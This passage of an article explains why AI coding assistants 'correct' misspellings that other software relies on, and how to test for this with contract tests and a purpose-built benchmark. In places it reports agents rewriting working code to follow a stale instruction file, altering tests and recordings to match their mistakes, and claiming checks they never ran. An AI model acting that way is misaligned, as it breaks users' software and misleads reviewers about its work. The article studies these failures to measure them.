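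Strict mode has disadvantages too. Anthropic limits how complex a tool's definition can be, and Ronacher presumes this is why Claude Code doesn't use strict mode. He also thinks restricting a model's output can make it worse.

### Exact and tolerant edit matching

Assistants often edit code by search and replace. The model supplies the old text and the new text, and a tool replaces one with the other. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude's text editor tool, the old text has to match the file exactly, including spaces. The sample code returns an error if the old text appears nowhere in the file or more than once, but it doesn't check the new text.

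Suppose that a file contains `arrived = parcel["recieved_at"]` and the assistant wants to convert the date to local time. It has to write the key twice, once in each text:

| Key in the old text | Key in the new text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `recieved_at` | `recieved_at` | The edit works and the name survives |
| `received_at` | `received_at` | The tool rejects the edit |
| `recieved_at` | `received_at` | The tool accepts the edit, and the lookup breaks |

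The rejection is useful because the assistant will probably reread the file before its next attempt, which puts the exact spelling back in the model's context. But exact matching can't catch the mistake in the last row. Anthropic recommends checking a file after each edit, but its sample check looks only for syntax errors, so it would miss a wrong string key.

The assistant can reduce the risk by replacing less text. In the shop's `Referer` function, it could have replaced only the words `direct visit`, without retyping the line that contains the header name. If it rewrites the whole file instead, there is no old text to compare, and it has to copy every name.

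A short function can watch for names that disappear:

```python
FROZEN = ["recieved_at", "Referer"]

def lost_names(before, after):
    return [name for name in FROZEN
            if after.count(name) < before.count(name)]
```

The check compares a file's text before and after an edit and lists the frozen names that now occur less often. It would catch the error in the last row of the table, but it would also flag names in lines that the assistant deleted on purpose. It would miss a new line written with the dictionary spelling, because no frozen name has disappeared.

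Most rejected edits probably have nothing to do with spelling. Sweep, which makes a coding assistant for JetBrains editors, found that about 13% of its search-and-replace edits failed. In 77% of those failures, the old text wasn't in the file. Sometimes the model had reproduced the code incorrectly, and sometimes the file had changed since the model read it. Often, the editor had deleted spaces at the ends of lines when saving the file. Sweep began removing those spaces from the model's output first, and the failure rate fell to 8%.

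Rejections waste time, so developers have a reason to accept text that almost matches. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, a blog post based on observing the tool's behavior, describes a cautious way of doing this. The tool tries an exact match first, then ignores the difference between straight and curly quotation marks. It also removes line numbers the model copied by mistake. Neither repair treats two spellings of a name as the same. The tool also refuses to edit a file that the model hasn't read in full, so the model has at least seen the exact name.

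Tolerant matching becomes dangerous when a tool accepts any text that is similar enough. `recieved_at` and `received_at` differ in two characters. If the assistant quotes a 400-character block and gets only those two wrong, the quotation is 99.5% correct. A tool that requires a 95% match would accept it and insert the new text, probably with the same wrong name. Longer quotations make this worse because each wrong letter counts for less. A safer tool could ignore quotation marks and trailing spaces but still require every letter, digit and underscore to match.

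### Contract tests

A contract test checks that a program can read the messages another program sends, and that it sends messages the other program accepts. The test takes the expected spelling from a real message, so it can catch a false correction no matter how it got into the code.

The shop could save a real reply from the courier and an order that the courier has accepted, then test its code against both:

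```python
import json
from pathlib import Path

def load(name):
    return json.loads(Path("recordings", name).read_text())

def test_reads_real_reply():
    parcel = read_parcel(load("courier_reply.json"))
    assert parcel.received_at == "2026-09-14T08:30:00Z"

def test_sends_accepted_order():
    assert build_order(EXAMPLE_ORDER) == load("accepted_order.json")
```

If an assistant changes the key in `read_parcel` to `received_at`, the first test fails because the recorded reply has no such field. The test would also fail if the code used `get`, because the date would be `None`. The second test compares every field name and value in a new order with the accepted one. If the recording contains `delivery_adress` and the code now writes `delivery_address`, the test fails.

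A contract test should be as strict as the program that receives the message. These tests compare field names letter by letter but ignore field order and the spaces between fields, which normally make no difference in JSON. A test for `Referer` should also ignore capitalization, because HTTP header names are not case-sensitive.

The recordings need protection too, since an assistant asked to fix typos could change them along with the code. The shop should exclude the `recordings` folder from its spell checker and tell assistants not to edit it. When a recording needs to change, a script should fetch a new one from the courier's test system.

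A recording only tests the fields it contains, so each optional field needs to appear in at least one recorded reply. A service that still supports old phone apps should keep a recording from each version. Recordings can become outdated, so the shop should regularly run the first test on a fresh reply. If the courier corrects `recieved_at`, the saved reply will still pass but the fresh one will fail.

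## How to measure an assistant's false corrections

A contract test catches a false correction in one project, but it doesn't show how often an assistant makes them. To compare two assistants, or to find out whether a list of frozen names works, a team needs a set of tasks with known answers. No published benchmark appears to test whether an assistant keeps a misspelled name that other software depends on, so the team would have to build its own. The nearest dataset, VarTypo, pairs 1,023 misspelled variable names with their corrections. *VarCLR* (2021) introduced it to test a method of correcting spelling, so the correction is always the right answer.

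### Pairs of tasks

If every task contained a frozen misspelling, an assistant that never corrects anything would get a perfect score. Half the tasks should therefore contain true typos, and the letters alone shouldn't show which are which. The simplest way to achieve this is to use the same code twice:

```python
def dispatch_day(parcel):
    return parcel.get("shipmnet_date")
```

The request in both tasks is "Fix the typos in this project." In the frozen task, a saved reply from the courier contains `shipmnet_date`, so the key has to stay. In the typo task, the reply contains `shipment_date`, so the function has never found a date and the assistant should correct the key. An assistant that always corrects the key, or never does, gets half the answers right. To reliably do better, it has to use the evidence in the reply.

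A related benchmark shows why a test needs both kinds of task. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 reports of bugs that somebody had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. With only the bug report as a prompt, the agents made unwanted changes in 35 to 65% of cases. An added instruction to reproduce the bug first, and change nothing if it was gone, helped a great deal. But on 150 other tasks, where an earlier fix had failed and the code was still broken, the same instruction made agents more likely to leave it broken:

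| Error | Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed working code | Bug report only | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Changed working code | With the added instruction | 19.5% | 11.5% |
| Left broken code alone | Bug report only | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Left broken code alone | With the added instruction | 81.3% | 93.6% |

A team that measured only unwanted changes would have called the instruction a success. An instruction to preserve odd spellings could have the same side effect.

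The test also needs many different misspellings, because a model may correct one and keep another. In *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that transcribe historical documents from Uruguay, Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelled Spanish word `avejas` but preserved another, `permamentes`. For invented names, the team could use MulTypo, a typo generator described in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025). A language model judged MulTypo's typos more natural than those of a simpler method.

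Real typos are easy to collect. The *GitHub Typo Corpus* (2019) contains more than 350,000 edits from public projects. *TSSB-3M* (2022) looked for typos that broke code by searching a collection of one-statement bug fixes for those that changed at most two characters. But somebody has to check each example before using it, since an edit that looks like a typo fix may be a false correction.

### Varying the request, the name and the evidence

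The right answer depends on what the user asked for:

| Request | Frozen task | Typo task |
|---|---|---|
| Fix an unrelated crash | Keep `shipmnet_date` | Leave the key, but report that the lookup fails |
| Write a new function that reads the date | Use `shipmnet_date` | Use `shipment_date` |
| Fix all typos | Keep `shipmnet_date` and list it | Correct it to `shipment_date` |

The team should also vary how well known the name is, since an assistant that keeps `Referer` may still change `shipmnet_date`. They should pair `Referer` with a real typo, such as `Referer-Policy` for `Referrer-Policy`. If the names are invented, the model can't have seen the answer in training. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), which compared agents on cleaner and messier versions of the same code, included private projects for the same reason.

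Finally, the availability of the evidence can vary. The courier's reply can be in the prompt, in a folder that the assistant has to search, or missing from the project. Gloaguen and colleagues did something similar when they removed the project's history and the ready-made setup for running its tests. The share of tasks in which the agent correctly left the code alone fell from 65.0% to 50.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 60.5% to 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini.

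When the evidence is absent, the frozen task and the typo task look identical to the assistant, so it can get both right only by luck. It should leave the key unchanged and say that it couldn't check. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat unsolvable tasks similarly in *Accepted but Wrong*, which tests how well models repair programs after a software update. Where no correct repair existed, they counted declining to release one as the right outcome.

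### A counterpart the assistant cannot edit

Because an assistant can change the project's tests and saved replies to match its mistake, the team needs its own counterpart, a small stand-in for the courier's service that the assistant can't edit. In frozen tasks it sends the original misspelling, and in typo tasks the standard spelling. Each run has five steps:

1. Copy the project into a fresh folder.
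2. Give the assistant the request, then save its reply and the changed files.
3. Restore the original tests and saved replies.
4. Run the changed code against the counterpart.
5. Check that the right date arrives and that the code does what the user asked.

Restoring the original tests can change the result considerably. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gave agents an `AGENTS.md` file that contradicted the existing code. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file. Once restored, the original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

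The counterpart's replies have to include the date even if it is optional, just like the recorded replies in a contract test. Chen and colleagues found that a check using only typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs in their main set. Adding one input designed around the documented change cut that to 6.5%. The extra input helped less when models wrote whole programs. Among GPT-5.6-luna's few wrong programs that ran without errors, the share that got through fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%.

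Running the assistant's code is a better test than searching it for the misspelled name. A search would find that name in code that accepts both spellings, which works, but the assistant might also leave the name in a comment and use the corrected spelling in the lookup, which fails. If the team does compare names as text, only an exact match should count. In *Neural Variable Name Repair* (2025), `module` received about 93 points of partial credit when the right answer was `_module`.

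Before testing any assistant, the team should run each task with a correct answer and a wrong one to check that the scoring distinguishes them. Step 5 also has to check whether the assistant did the requested work, because an assistant that returns every file unchanged makes no false corrections.

### Two error rates and a separate score for reports

The team can then calculate two rates:

- **False-correction rate:** the number of frozen tasks in which the assistant replaced the required misspelling, divided by all frozen tasks.
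- **Missed-correction rate:** the number of typos the assistant left, divided by all typos that it was asked to correct and had enough evidence to correct safely.

Leaving a misspelling alone doesn't count as a missed correction when the task is an unrelated bug fix, because nobody asked the assistant to correct the spelling. If the assistant copies a typo into a new function, the team should count that separately.

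Combining the two rates into one accuracy score would hide the difference in how much time each kind of error wastes. Suppose assistant A makes 3 false corrections in 100 frozen tasks and misses 10 of 100 typos, while assistant B makes 1 false correction and misses 40 typos. If a broken contract wastes 240 minutes and a surviving typo wastes 2, as in the earlier example, A's 13 errors waste 740 minutes and B's 41 errors waste only 320. Which assistant is better also depends on how many frozen names and typos the team's own code contains.

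The team should score an assistant's reports separately from its edits. If the assistant wrongly changes a key but mentions the change, the developer has a chance to undo it before release. The team can record whether the assistant disclosed each false correction, whether it reported a failing lookup during an unrelated fix, and whether it claimed to have checked something it never opened. The team should also count needless warnings about names that work, because otherwise an assistant could earn full marks by listing every odd word.

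### How many tasks are enough

Suppose an assistant makes 6 false corrections in 200 frozen tasks. The measured rate is 3%, but another 200 tasks would probably give a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For small percentages, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

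Here *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of tasks and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.03 and *n* = 200, the interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), doesn't work when there are no failures, because it gives a range of 0% to 0%.

A perfect score doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Even if the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 tasks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For equally strong evidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 tasks without a failure.

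These rates matter because agents work at a large scale. Gloaguen and colleagues write of agents that process thousands of changes a week. Suppose an agent makes 5,000 edits a week and one in 50 involves a frozen misspelling, which gives it 100 chances to make a false correction:

| True rate | False corrections per week | Per year | Chance that one name survives 50 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 52 | 61% |
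| 3% | 3 | 156 | 22% |
| 6.4% | 6.4 | 333 | 4% |

The last column assumes that edits are independent and that nobody repairs the name between them. Compilers and tests would catch some of these mistakes, but an assistant that looks nearly perfect on 200 tasks could still regularly cause silent failures.

The calculations also assume that the tasks are independent. If the team makes 200 tasks from only 20 names, with ten variations of each, all 6 failures could come from one name that the model often miscopies. The Wilson interval would then be much too narrow. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which tested agents on several versions of each task, calculated its intervals by repeatedly resampling the original tasks and keeping all the runs of each task together. A team with few names should resample the names in the same way, keeping all the variations of each name together.

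Splitting the results by several factors at once leaves few tasks in each group. Three requests, two levels of fame and three levels of evidence make 18 combinations, so 200 frozen tasks provide about 11 for each. Even if the assistant makes no mistakes in 11 tasks, its true error rate for that combination could be as high as 24%. Comparing one factor at a time, such as all the famous names against all the invented ones, is safer.

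When two assistants attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that exactly one of them fails help show which is better. Suppose assistant A fails 6 tasks and B fails 12, including 4 that both fail. That leaves 2 tasks that only A fails and 8 that only B fails. If the assistants were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 11% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that A is better. Gloaguen and colleagues used this calculation, called McNemar's test, to compare prompts.

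### What existing benchmarks would miss

The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) comes close to measuring both kinds of error. It inserts bugs into working programs and keeps only those that make a test fail. It measures precision, roughly the share of a model's changed lines that were necessary for the repair, and recall, the share of bugs the model fixed. The main set has 5,751 programs with one-line bugs, and a harder set has 484 with longer bugs. On the harder set, GPT-5.5 passed the tests more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (84.3% against 75.8%), but its precision was lower (60.9% against 77.8%).

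A false correction on an otherwise untouched line would reduce precision, but no more than a harmless extra line would. If the string key is on the same line as the bug, the model can fix the bug, change the key and still get a perfect precision score, provided the tests don't check the key. A single wrong key also barely changes the over-editing study's excess edit distance.

The prompts in the benchmark's main tests also included an instruction to make minimal edits. On a smaller sample, dropping that instruction lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision by 40 percentage points. Teams should therefore test an assistant with the prompts their developers actually use.

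*EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses more natural requests, collected from programmers who used an editing extension in the code editor VS Code. Chi and colleagues wrote unit tests for 109 distinct problems. With translations, the set has 540 problems, and the best of 40 models, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 64.8%. (The conference version, *EDIT-Bench* (2026), has 545.) But they removed trivial and stylistic requests, which would probably exclude most spelling corrections.

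*Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) audits EDIT-Bench and an older benchmark, CanItEdit. Neither has any tasks for documentation or routine maintenance, which would normally include requests to fix typos. EDIT-Bench has a median of 4 tests per problem and CanItEdit has 13. For 39 EDIT-Bench problems, the tests ran less than three quarters of the edited lines, and 59% of those test suites would not detect changes outside the part the user wanted edited. In one problem, a model could add the requested feature to a neural network, silently alter the size of another component and still pass.

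CanItEdit's tests are better because they run nearly every line, but a test like this can still repeat a wrong key. The audit also found that 11 of the 15 EDIT-Bench problems that no model solved had faults in the benchmark, such as a missing file or an impossible expected answer. This is a good reason to try known answers first.

EDIT-Bench could still be a useful starting point. It makes the model reproduce the whole file for every request, so the model has to copy every name in it. A team could add a frozen key to each file and run the edited file against a counterpart that uses the original spelling. This would measure false corrections during unrelated edits, but the team would still have to write the typo tasks itself.
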